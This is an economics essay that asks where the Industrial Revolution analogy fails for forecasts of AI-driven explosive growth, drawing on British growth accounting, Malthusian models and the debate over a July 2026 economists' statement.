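# Where the Industrial Revolution analogy fails for AI-driven growth

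## Britain's growth record and the economics needed to read it

The Industrial Revolution was Britain's shift to sustained economic growth and mechanised industry, conventionally dated from about 1760 to the mid-nineteenth century. People who forecast the economic effects of artificial intelligence often refer to it because it is the standard example of an economy moving from very low growth to a lasting higher rate. Many of these forecasts concern an AI takeoff, a period of any length in which AI moves the economy from today's growth rate to a much higher one. The boldest predict explosive growth, with world output growing by 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the rate of today's frontier economies. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, but in under three years at 30%.

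The usefulness of Britain's experience to a forecaster depends on how closely the Industrial Revolution resembles AI-driven growth in which inputs are scarce, how machines affect workers, who does the inventing, and how fast inventions spread. Judging the resemblance requires some knowledge of what happened to British output and a little of the economics that historians use to explain it.

### Six centuries of growth

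No national accounts exist for medieval or early modern England, so historians reconstruct them. The most widely used estimates come from Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors, who added up what farms, industry and services produced in each year from 1270 to 1870, for England until 1700 and for Great Britain after that. Dividing by population gives real income per person. *English Economic Growth* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues) reports that real income per person grew by 0.20% a year between 1270 and 1700. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) starts in 1086 and gives growth of 0.13% a year up to 1700, then 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. The second period includes the whole Industrial Revolution, and at 0.48% a year income per person takes about 145 years to double.

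Averages over long periods hide when growth changed. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2017) extended the series to 1913 and fitted successive trend lines to it, each with its own constant growth rate. They treated the plague years 1348 to 1352 separately.

| Period | Trend growth of output per person (% a year) | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03 | about 2,300 |
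| 1663–1707 | 0.84 | 83 |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27 | 257 |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03 | 68 |

Growth first picked up in the 1660s, a century before the conventional start of the Industrial Revolution. It then slowed and stayed slow until 1822, a period that includes most of the decades textbooks treat as revolutionary. After first picking up, growth took most of two centuries to reach its full nineteenth-century rate. Other methods also point to an early start. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) dates the start of productivity growth to 1600.

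Broadberry and colleagues report average growth of 0.20% a year for 1270 to 1700, well above the trend of 0.03% before 1663. The Black Death explains much of the difference. It killed nearly half the population, and output per person settled about 40% higher before the old trend resumed. Economists call this a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in income that does not make it grow any faster afterwards. Spread over 430 years, that rise adds a little under 0.08% a year to the average, and the faster growth after 1663 adds nearly as much.

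These rates look more exact than they are. Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, guided by the narrative history, although they checked that nearby dates fitted no better. A more flexible smoothing method gave them the same broad shape, but with standard errors of about 0.8 percentage points, too large to establish a difference between any two periods. The narrow margins in the table depend on the assumption that growth ran along straight segments. The slow, stepped climb, which appears under both methods, is therefore more reliable than the second decimal place or the exact years of the breaks.

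### Total output, output per person, and acceleration

A country's total output can grow because each person produces more or because there are more people. Both happened in nineteenth-century Britain. Crafts and Mills estimate that trend growth of total output peaked at 2.27% a year in 1857, while output per person was growing at about 1%. Population growth accounts for most of the gap. Comparing a British figure for income per person with a forecast of world output therefore mixes two different quantities. This is an easy mistake because writers on AI and growth commonly mean total output. Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, for example, uses "growth rate" for the growth of total output.

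A growth rate is also different from a change in that rate. An economy that grows 3% every year for a century grows quickly but never accelerates. Britain's trend growth per person accelerated, almost quadrupling from 0.27% to 1.03% a year, but even the higher rate was slow by the standards of the later twentieth century. A move from 3% to 30% would be a proportionally larger acceleration, to a rate far above any in the British record.

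### What grew

Cotton grew most conspicuously. Before the Industrial Revolution the British cotton industry had struggled to survive; by the 1830s it was the country's most important manufacturing industry. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Industrial Revolution* (2018) credits almost all of that rise to machinery and the disciplined factories that housed it. Coal, iron and steam power grew alongside cotton, and each helped the others grow. Collieries used steam engines to pump water from the pits. Engine builders needed accurately bored cylinders, which boring machines could produce only once iron parts had replaced wooden ones. Iron was plentiful because smelters had switched from charcoal, made from wood, to coke, made from coal. Later, mostly from the 1830s on, railways bought and carried both iron and coal.

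Growth rose more sharply in industry than in the economy as a whole. Crafts and Mills estimate that trend growth in industrial output peaked at 2.99% a year in 1842, and they regard the rise in industrial growth as the hallmark of the Industrial Revolution.

### A production function

Economists separate the sources of growth with a production function, a formula that relates output to the inputs behind it. The usual one is

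Y = A K^a L^(1-a)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, vehicles) and L is labour, which historians measure in hours worked where they can. Capital and labour are factors of production (inputs used to produce output). Land is another factor, but this version leaves it out. The exponent a, which is between zero and one, is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1%. Economists usually set it equal to the share of national income that goes to profits.

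A stands for total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of inputs. It rises when the same amount of capital and labour produces more, for example because of a better loom or a better-run mill. Economists can't observe A directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting the growth due to capital and labour from total output growth. The result therefore also includes any errors in the other figures.

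Returns to scale describe how much output rises when every input rises in the same proportion. In this function the exponents add up to one, which makes returns constant: twice the capital and twice the labour give exactly twice the output. Things go differently when only one input grows. Take a = 0.4, A = 1, and an economy with 100 units of capital and 100 of labour, so that output is also 100. Hold labour fixed and add capital:

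| Capital | Labour | Output | Gain from the last 100 units of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 200 | 100 | 132 | 32 |
| 300 | 100 | 155 | 23 |
| 400 | 100 | 174 | 19 |

Each further batch of machines adds less output than the one before, because the same number of workers must operate more machines. These diminishing returns eventually stop growth that relies on capital alone. Suppose this economy invests 20% of its output every year and 5% of its capital wears out. At the start it builds 20 units of capital and loses 5. As capital grows, wear rises in proportion to it, but output, and therefore investment, rises more slowly. At about 1,008 units of capital, output is 252 and investment is 50, which is just enough to replace what wears out. Capital has by then grown tenfold and output two and a half times, and growth stops unless labour or A rises.

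Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that people can enlarge its stock by investing output. Land is not accumulable in this sense, and neither is labour in an ordinary economy. A mill owner can buy more looms with this year's profits, but additional workers have to be born or move in from somewhere else. Total factor productivity is therefore the only lasting source of growth per worker in the function as it stands.

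### Why historians lowered the early figures

The same function, restated in growth rates, gives the method known as growth accounting:

growth of Y = a × growth of K + (1 − a) × growth of L + growth of A

Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, applied it to the best data then available. His results, in % a year, are these:

| Period | Output | Capital | Hours worked | Total factor productivity |
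|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.02 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 1.59 | 1.33 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 3.00 | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 0.32 | 1.34 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.86 | 1.90 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

With a at 0.4, capital contributed 0.4 × 1.59, or 0.64 points, to growth from 1800 to 1830, and labour contributed 0.6 × 1.33, or 0.80. Output grew by 1.62, which leaves 0.19 points for productivity. Britain produced more in those decades mainly because it had more workers, more hours of work and more equipment.

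In 1981, Charles Feinstein estimated that output grew by 2.7% a year from 1801 to 1830 and productivity by 1.3%, seven times the present estimate. He relied on Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, whose 1962 study had shaped a generation's view of the period. Wrigley recalls in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* that they found a marked acceleration in national output over the half-century or so from the late eighteenth century, strong enough to raise output per head even while population grew faster than at any time before or since. This fitted the economist W. W. Rostow's idea of a "take-off", in which an economy moves into sustained growth within a few decades.

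Deane and Cole estimated money income in selected years and converted it into real output with an unsuitable price index. An index that understates inflation, or overstates a fall in prices, overstates real growth. Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley argued in the 1980s and early 1990s that output had grown much more slowly, and Broadberry's group, which measured production directly, later produced slightly lower estimates still for 1800 to 1830. The correction to output growth accounts for almost the whole fall in estimated productivity growth. The choice of exponent matters little. Using Feinstein's 0.5 with the new figures lowers the productivity residual only from 0.19 to 0.16.

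According to Crafts, Britain's economy grew slowly in an age of famous inventions mainly because the inventive industries were small. If an industry makes up 5% of the economy and grows by 10% a year, it adds half a percentage point to national growth, while farming, building and domestic service carry on much as before. Drawing on Crafts's work, Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) notes that the gains from steam also came late, after 1830.

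The revised picture has held up despite new evidence on employment. Historians found that Britain already had far more industrial workers in the mid-eighteenth century than the scholars of the 1980s had assumed. If fewer workers moved into industry during the Industrial Revolution, more of industry's growth must have come from higher output per worker. In an earlier paper, Crafts found that industrial productivity had indeed grown faster than he and Harley once thought, though still more slowly than the older writers claimed; their account of the whole economy remained "basically intact". The revised picture is less secure on working hours. In one alternative set of estimates, people worked considerably longer in 1800 than in 1760, which would mean that output per hour fell over those forty years.

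Gregory Clark of the University of California, Davis, dissents more broadly. He works from incomes rather than production, and estimates that English incomes at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no higher than 400 years earlier. In *The Industrial Revolution*, he describes efficiency growth rising from close to zero to close to 1% a year, apparently within 50 years of 1800. Crafts reaches a similar end point, with productivity growth passing 1% in the 1850s and 1860s. They disagree about growth before the change, and so about how abrupt the change was, though even on Clark's account it took about two generations.

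### AI systems in late 2026

AI is a much younger technology. Most economically important AI systems today are large language models, programs that developers train on enormous quantities of text and then train further to follow instructions, reason through problems and operate other software. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new leading models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 accepts text and images, can take in about a million tokens (words or fragments of words) at once, and replies in text. In Anthropic's own tests, it scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a set of tasks on an ordinary computer, and, with tools, 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. OpenAI offers its recent models for coding, professional work and "computer use", in which the model operates an ordinary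 computer for its user.

In August 2026, Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reported in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI systems had begun to produce original proofs for long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The models' skill at hacking led the US government to place temporary export controls on an earlier Claude model days after its release. Binder still treats AI that can do all human cognitive work as a future development. His forecast of an economy that doubles its output roughly every year assumes such AI and a very large number of robots.

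## What the analogy claims and what would count as its failure

An argument by analogy starts from accepted similarities between two things and infers a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains that the conclusion usually does not follow with certainty and that its support can be strong or weak. Forecasters draw several conclusions from the Industrial Revolution, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

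| Argument | Historical premise | Assumption linking it to AI | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Growth once rose more than tenfold | What happened to growth once can happen again | AI could raise growth tenfold |
| Mechanism | Growth rose because output escaped the limit that land had set | AI will remove the limit that labour now sets | Growth will rise again |
| Pace | Faster growth took generations to arrive | Economies absorb new technology about as slowly now as then | AI's effects will take generations |

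The writer Jason Crawford uses a version of each in one chapter, in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*. He expects growth to reach double digits eventually, thinks capital alone might drive the economy, and thinks the transition will probably take decades. These views are compatible because the first concerns the size of the change, the second its cause, and the third its duration.

### Precedent

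Crawford compares growth rates of world output across the ages: under a hundredth of a percent a year in the stone age, a fraction of a percent in the agricultural age, and a few percent in the industrial age. He reasons that if the pattern continues, a fourth age would bring sustained double-digit growth, and that AI is the best candidate to start it.

The analogy is hard to refute as a claim about what is possible, because one case is enough to show that growth rates can rise by a large factor. But the size of the factor depends on where the comparison starts. In Crafts and Mills's estimates for Britain, trend growth per person after 1822 was about 34 times the rate before 1663, but less than four times the rate between 1707 and 1822. The first multiple is so large because the rate before 1663 was near zero.

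A more ambitious version treats the Industrial Revolution as one stretch of a very long trend. Ben Garfinkel examined this version in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. The economist Michael Kremer had claimed in 1993 that, from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. A general form of the claim is

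growth rate of Y = s × Y^b

where Y is output (or population, which stands in for output in the distant past) and s is a constant. If b is zero, the growth rate never changes. If b is one, the growth rate doubles whenever output does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the next 250, and output becomes infinite within 2,000 years. Any b above zero eventually has the same result. Kremer's trend, continued without a pause, would have reached infinite growth early in the twenty-first century. Nobody expects that literally, but some forecasters take the trend as a reason to expect further acceleration.

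Garfinkel found very little evidence for the trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When Garfinkel fitted the formula to population estimates up to 1700, the plausible values of b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes zero. He gives his own result little weight because it relies on the same poor data. He is confident that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but sees almost no evidence that the rise continued an older pattern.

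The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, largely accepted the complaint about data. He showed how much the case for past acceleration depends on the population estimate for a single date. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would imply 13,000-fold growth, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. If population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives about hundredfold growth, which is much more plausible. Christiano's answer to whether history points to a coming acceleration was "maybe, maybe not" both before and after Garfinkel's essay. He considers even that answer an important correction to the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past.

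David Roodman, who had modelled long-run growth for the funder Open Philanthropy, objected that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether b equals one, when any value above zero leads to an explosion. Roodman estimates b at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. He also conceded that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, because output in 1820 was surprisingly high compared with what his model predicted from data up to 1700.

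Even if past accelerations in growth were separate episodes, another could still follow. Roodman pointed to the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2000 extrapolated from past jumps in growth to a new era in which output doubles within days or weeks. Garfinkel agreed that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice, with farming and with industry, should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. But that estimate is not tied to a date or to AI.

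Garfinkel leans towards what he calls a phase transition, in which some barrier fell, or some new feedback began, and the economy moved fairly quickly from slow growth to fast. He cites how local the event was. China had something like thirty times Britain's population and was similarly advanced, yet historians typically think it made negligible technological progress in the same period. This fits poorly with a theory in which growth speeds up because more people have more ideas. If Garfinkel is right, the Industrial Revolution had a particular cause, and a forecaster needs to know whether AI would supply a similar one.

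### Mechanism

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia currently on leave at Anthropic, proposes such a cause in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. He argues that land was the bottleneck before industrialisation, because its supply was fixed while the population could grow. Industrial technology and machines removed that limit, and labour became the scarce input, which is why wages rose so far. AI systems and robots able to do both mental and physical work would make labour reproducible too, and growth would accelerate again. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also base their case for explosive growth on labour becoming reproducible.

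*Explosive growth from substitution* supports the historical half of the argument with estimates by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. Population, wages and capital all grew quickly in Britain after 1750. If the economy had still depended on land as heavily as before, land would have become scarcer relative to everything else and rents would have soared, but they stayed almost flat. According to the essay, this is because coal, which takes little land to produce, replaced wood and other energy grown on the land. The essay calls the resulting growth "explosive", but British output per person grew at only about 1% a year in the nineteenth century. Even if the mechanism is right, the British case therefore gives no direct support for 30% growth.

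### Pace

Kishtainy stresses how late the gains from steam arrived, and attributes the delay partly to the small size of the industries that used steam and partly to reorganisation. Employers had to move workers into factories to use steam, just as they later had to rebuild production lines to use electricity. Given this history, Kishtainy considers it too optimistic to expect immediate gains from a new technology.

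Crawford reaches a similar view by looking at a longer history. Farming spread about a kilometre a year over thousands of years. Inventors built steam engines in the early 1700s, but horses still pulled most ploughs and carriages two centuries later. He expects AI to take decades to spread because people, working at human speed, have to adapt it to each new use.

Neither writer thinks AI will take as long as steam did. The transitions Crawford describes shorten from millennia to centuries to decades. Kishtainy finds that computing and communications raised productivity with unprecedented speed compared with early steam, and thinks AI's gains may come sooner than those of earlier technologies. Their evidence is good reason to expect some delay, but it doesn't establish how long the delay will be.

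### Which differences matter

Any two events 250 years apart differ in many ways, so a list of differences proves little by itself. In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse offered a way to sort them. In her analysis, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises, a fruitful scientific analogy matches similar parts of two systems, and causal relations connect the parts within each system. For example, loudness in sound corresponds to brightness in light, and pitch corresponds to colour.

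Her emphasis on causes suggests a test for the Industrial Revolution analogy. A difference between that period and AI-driven growth weakens an argument from the analogy only if it alters what made growth in Britain rise as far, or as slowly, as it did.

AI is digital and steam engines were not, but this difference fails the test. Steam contributed little to national growth at first because the industries using it were small, and a small digital industry would have contributed just as little. Being digital could matter indirectly, for instance by making AI cheap to copy. The relevant difference would then be the cost of copying, and one would have to show that the cost of building engines held steam back.

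*Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) argues that AI resembles written language more than the steam engine, because AI amplifies the mind and steam amplified muscle. In its production function for mental work, AI multiplies human mental capacity and effort. But the same equation would describe a steam engine if muscle power replaced mental capacity. Fixed multipliers also raise only the level of output, not its long-run growth rate. The contrast between mind and muscle may still matter, but showing that would require evidence that a shortage of muscle limited output in 1760 and that a shortage of thought limits it now.

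A difference in what limits output does pass the test. If British growth rose because coal and machines made output less dependent on land, AI would have to make output less dependent on labour to have a similar effect. *Explosive growth from substitution* finds little sign of this so far, since labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. Labour also has far more varied uses than farmland had. People might remain necessary in the supply chain for AI, or in fields such as health care, where demand grows quickly as incomes rise. This considerably weakens the mechanism argument but barely affects the bare claim of precedent, which does not depend on why growth rose.

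The test relies on an account of what caused the Industrial Revolution, and historians disagree about the causes. Garfinkel summarises Robert Allen's account, in which expanding trade made English wages unusually high, and high wages together with cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing. Someone who accepts Allen's account would treat the price of labour relative to energy as an important point of comparison, while someone who accepts Kremer's would look first at how many minds, human or artificial, are producing ideas.

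### Which way a failure points

If the analogy fails, it no longer supports its conclusion about AI-driven growth, but the opposite conclusion may be no better supported. Whether growth would be faster or slower than the analogy implies depends on which cause of growth has changed.

The pace argument relies partly on new industries starting small. An industry that starts at 1% of the economy would take about 48 years to make up half of it if its output grew by 10% a year relative to everything else, but only about 13 years if its relative output doubled every two years. If AI industries kept up the faster rate, the old timetable would be too slow.

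The varied uses of labour, by contrast, are a reason to expect slower growth. If AI replaces people in some work but not in the rest, the remaining work can hold back output, and growth rises later or by less than the mechanism argument implies. Garfinkel's doubts about ancient population figures widen the range of reasonable forecasts, because they remove a reason for expecting an explosion without supplying evidence that growth will stay near 3%.

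### The July 2026 statement and its critics

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a three-paragraph statement comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the statement's organisers. The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame".

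The sentence uses "may" and "could" rather than making a forecast, and it gives no probability, growth rate or number of years. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) counted nearly 2,000 signatories two days later and attributed the broad agreement to the statement's tight and vague wording. People also signed for different reasons. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, one of the laureates, said he wanted to redirect AI towards complementing workers. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how many economists expect explosive growth.

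The statement uses the Industrial Revolution to indicate the size of the change but not its timing, and gives no reason for either choice. Korinek commented separately that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, and that AI "may give us only a few years". Cunningham, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, compared the situation to driving in fog. Fortune (2026) read the statement as an admission that economists are flying blind. On that reading, the signatories doubt that AI will follow the Industrial Revolution's timetable but don't know what timetable to expect instead.

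Others see AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology, one that has many uses and raises productivity throughout the economy, as electricity did. Kishtainy takes this view, as do the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect slow adoption. Andrew McAfee, who has worked with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, declined to sign the open letter. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* he calls an economic transformation "somewhere between likely and certain" but objects to the words "vastly shorter". He does not believe that AI will transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030, but the signatories do not claim that it will. In his own redraft, McAfee allows that the benefits and shocks "might come quickly", so he and the signatories are closer on timing than his refusal suggests. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution attacked the call for policymakers to steer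 AI but granted that its effects might be big.

In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer transformed societies very gradually, and that AI is beginning to emerge as another. He argues that the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions would be AI's closest analogues only if it ultimately takes over human labour in most domains.

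## A Malthusian economy then, a growing economy now

Before the Industrial Revolution, income per person in England barely rose from one century to the next. In today's richest economies it grows by about 2% a year. Anyone who uses Britain's acceleration as a precedent must therefore decide what an equally large acceleration would mean for an economy that is already growing. The implied growth rate can be 2.8% or 29% a year, depending on how one measures the size of the acceleration.

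Historians call the economy before the Industrial Revolution Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows faster when incomes are higher. In a Malthusian economy, population growth absorbs gains in output, so income per person barely rises in the long run.

### How population absorbs gains

A small model shows how this happens:

y = A (T/L)^b

Here y is income per person, A is productivity, T is the amount of land and L is the population. The exponent b, which is different from the b in Kremer's formula, lies between zero and one and measures how heavily production depends on land. Land is fixed, so a larger population leaves less of it for each person, and income per person falls. With b at 0.5, doubling the population cuts income per person by 29%. Halving the population raises it by 41%, close to the 40% rise in output per person that followed the Black Death.

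In the model, population rises when income exceeds subsistence, the level at which births equal deaths, and falls when income drops below it. Subsistence in this sense can be well above bare survival, because birth and death rates also depend on marriage customs, hygiene and violence.

Now let productivity grow at a steady rate g while population grows at a rate n. Income per person then changes at the rate

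growth of y = g − b × n

If population is constant at first, income rises at the full rate g. Higher income makes population grow, which crowds the land and slows the rise in income. Income stops rising when b × n equals g, and population then keeps growing at the rate g/b.

If productivity grows 0.1% a year and b is 0.5, population growth settles at 0.2% a year. Each year better methods add 0.1% to income per person, and crowding takes away 0.5 × 0.2%, which is also 0.1%. After a thousand years productivity has risen 2.7-fold and population 7.4-fold, but people are no richer. Total output has also risen 7.4-fold, so an observer who looked only at total output would see progress.

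Income settles above subsistence, because population keeps growing only if income stays above that level. Faster productivity growth therefore makes income settle at a higher level. For income to keep rising, productivity must keep accelerating, population must stop responding to income, or production must become less dependent on land.

### Measuring productivity with wages and population

Economists can also use the equation to measure productivity in centuries that left no national accounts. If they know income, population and b, they can solve for A. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse et al., *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) uses this idea.

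They worked with ten-year averages from the 1250s to the 1860s. Their main wage series, compiled by Gregory Clark, covers unskilled building workers. For population, they used figures from Wrigley and his co-authors after 1540 and their own estimates for the earlier period, based on Clark's work with manorial and tax records. They used wages as a proxy for income per person, assuming that employers competed for workers and paid them what an extra worker added to output.

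Bouscasse and colleagues estimated b using the Black Death, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. Comparing wages and population in any two decades would not have worked, because productivity might have changed as well. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s, when landlords and a statute of 1351 tried to hold wages down. Wages rose by about 0.7% for each 1% fall in population. In a fuller model that includes capital, the weight of land in production is estimated at 0.54.

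Much of the result is visible without statistical analysis. Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose substantially. Between 1450 and 1600, the population recovered and wages fell again. By the 1630s, wages and population were almost exactly what they had been around 1300, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. After that, wages and population rose together.

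In the statistical model, productivity growth most likely began in 1600, but that date is uncertain. The simplest version of the model gives a 59% probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73% probability that it began before 1680.

Productivity growth accelerated a second time after 1800, and the estimated size of that acceleration depends heavily on how the model treats land. The figures below are average productivity growth in % per decade.

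| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Capital included, weight of land fixed | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Capital included, weight of land free to fall after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The paper prefers the last version, in which the weight of land in production falls. England had about 6 million people in 1740 and almost 20 million in 1860. If production had depended on land as heavily as before, so many extra workers would have pushed wages down sharply. Wages rose instead, so a model with a fixed weight of land has to assume an enormous increase in productivity. The nearly flat rents suggest that production came to depend less on land, and the paper infers from them that the weight of land fell from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860.

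The formula for income growth gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. England's population grew by about 1% a year between 1740 and 1860. That would lower the growth of income per person by about 0.54 percentage points a year with a land weight of 0.54, and by about 0.29 points with a weight of 0.29. The difference of a quarter of a point is large for an economy where income per person grew around 1% a year and productivity growth rose only from about 0.2% to about 0.5% a year.

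Clark's own productivity series shows England no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find productivity 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They trace part of the gap to an error in the better-known 2010 version of Clark's series, which produced a false fall of about a fifth between the 1540s and the 1550s. Clark corrected the error in 2016. Robert Allen's independent estimate for farming alone shows productivity rising 162% between 1500 and 1850, which is also hard to reconcile with no growth.

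The assumption about competitive wages is more vulnerable. Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"*, asked whether it was anachronistic for this period. *When did Growth Begin?* replies that underpayment by a constant proportion would not affect its results. Underpayment that shrank over time would look like productivity growth, but the paper says the distortion should be small if the change was slow. That reply is weaker than it seems, because productivity growth was slow too. Suppose workers received 80% of what they added to output in 1600 and all of it in 1800. Wages would have risen by a quarter for this reason alone, and the model would record productivity growth of nearly 0.9% per decade, more than two-fifths of its estimate for those centuries.

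How much people worked is also uncertain. One set of estimates suggests that English people worked many more days a year by 1800 than in the late Middle Ages. Using those figures raises estimated productivity growth to 3% per decade before 1800 and 6% afterwards, but doesn't change the estimate of when that growth began.

### Coal and the land it replaced

Wrigley explains the falling importance of land through energy. Almost all the energy in a pre-industrial economy came from plants. People ate crops, draught animals ate fodder, and households and workshops burned wood, so more energy for one purpose meant less land for the others. Coal eased this competition for land. The steam engine then extended coal's use from heating to driving machinery, which people, animals, wind and water had previously powered.

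Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce Wrigley's estimates of energy consumption in England and Wales. The table below rounds them to whole petajoules (one petajoule is about 278 million kilowatt-hours) and combines animals, people, firewood, wind and water into one non-coal category.

| Year | Coal | All other sources | Coal's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 7 | 58 | 11% |
| 1700 | 84 | 85 | 50% |
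| 1750 | 141 | 90 | 61% |
| 1800 | 409 | 108 | 79% |
| 1850 | 1,689 | 146 | 92% |

Total energy use grew nearly elevenfold between 1700 and 1850, and coal supplied 96% of the increase. All other sources combined grew by less than three-quarters. An economy that relied on crops and timber could not have expanded its energy supply nearly that fast.

Land may have begun to lose importance well before 1760, since coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, before steam engines were in use on any scale, and 61% in 1750. The model of Bouscasse and colleagues cannot show this, because their data on rents and capital begin in 1760 and they assume that land's weight was constant before then. If it was already falling, some of what they count as productivity growth after 1600 was the replacement of wood by coal. That would strengthen Wrigley's account and mean the change was even more gradual.

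### A weak trap

In England, population growth eroded income gains very slowly, although the word "Malthusian" suggests that any gain disappears quickly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population took 115 years to recover half of what it had lost on one version of their estimates, and 356 years on another.

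Because the response was so weak, modest productivity growth could make people much richer for a long time. In the model, productivity growth of 3% per decade would eventually double wages even with the old dependence on land, and 6% would quadruple them. This fits earlier golden ages, such as those of ancient Greece, Song China and the Dutch Republic, when incomes rose for generations before falling back. Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) likewise find that European countries had periods of growth before the Industrial Revolution that often lasted decades but eventually ended.

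Over a few decades, the pre-industrial economy differed less from a modern one than the label "Malthusian" implies, but the contrast is much clearer over centuries. If the economy depended on land as much as it is estimated to have in 1860, productivity growth of 6% per decade would eventually raise wages 18-fold, compared with fourfold under pre-industrial conditions. The link between income and births also weakened and then reversed in the late nineteenth century, so richer populations began to have fewer children.

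Modern rich countries have slow population growth and small farm sectors, so they already keep most of their productivity gains as higher income. Britain's growth in income per person rose partly because population growth on limited land began to offset less of its productivity gains. The same change could add almost nothing to growth in a rich country today.

### Three ways to transfer the acceleration

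Britain's acceleration is also hard to express as a multiple because growth started near zero. In the small model, income per person does not grow before the change. If population stopped responding to income, the same productivity growth of 0.1% a year would all go into income per person, which would then grow at 0.1% a year. That is an infinite multiple of the earlier rate, but income would still take about 700 years to double.

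In reality growth was slightly above zero. Suppose income per person grew by 0.07% a year at first, which is between Crafts and Mills's 0.03% and Broadberry's 0.13%, and then by 1.03% a year, Crafts and Mills's rate after 1822. A forecaster could apply this rise in growth to a modern economy, where income per person grows by 2% a year, in three ways.

| What stays the same | Calculation | Growth per person today (% a year) | Years to double |
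|---|---|---|---|
| The multiple | 2 × (1.03 / 0.07) | about 29 | 2.7 |
| The added percentage points | 2 + (1.03 − 0.07) | about 3 | 23 |
| The number of standard deviations | 2 + (1.03 − 0.07), adjusted for how much yearly growth varies | about 2.8 | 25 |

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the first kind of comparison when they ask whether AI could speed up growth by about an order of magnitude, "akin to" the effect of the Industrial Revolution. Multiples suit comparisons between economies of very different sizes and ages, but they are extremely sensitive to the earlier growth rate, the least certain number in the calculation. The next table keeps the later rate at 1.03% and changes only the earlier one.

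| Growth before the change (% a year) | Today's equivalent by multiple | Today's equivalent by added points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (Crafts and Mills, before 1663) | 69 | 3.0 |
| 0.07 | 29 | 3.0 |
| 0.13 (Broadberry, 1086–1700) | 16 | 2.9 |
| 0.20 (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 1270–1700) | 10 | 2.8 |

These estimates of medieval and early modern growth differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. But if we assume today's growth rate will rise by the same factor as in the Industrial Revolution, the forecast ranges from 10% to 69%, depending on which estimate we use. The choice of estimate hardly changes the forecast if we instead add the Industrial Revolution's increase in percentage points to today's rate.

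The third method comes from the economist Matt Clancy, who in July 2026 compared the acceleration with ordinary year-to-year variation in growth. He found that years of growth at ten times the long-run average were fairly common before industrialisation and are rare now, largely because average growth was so much lower then. When average growth is 0.1%, ten times the average is 1%, which one good harvest after a poor one could produce. Ten times a modern average of 2% is 20%, which rich economies almost never reach even for a single year.

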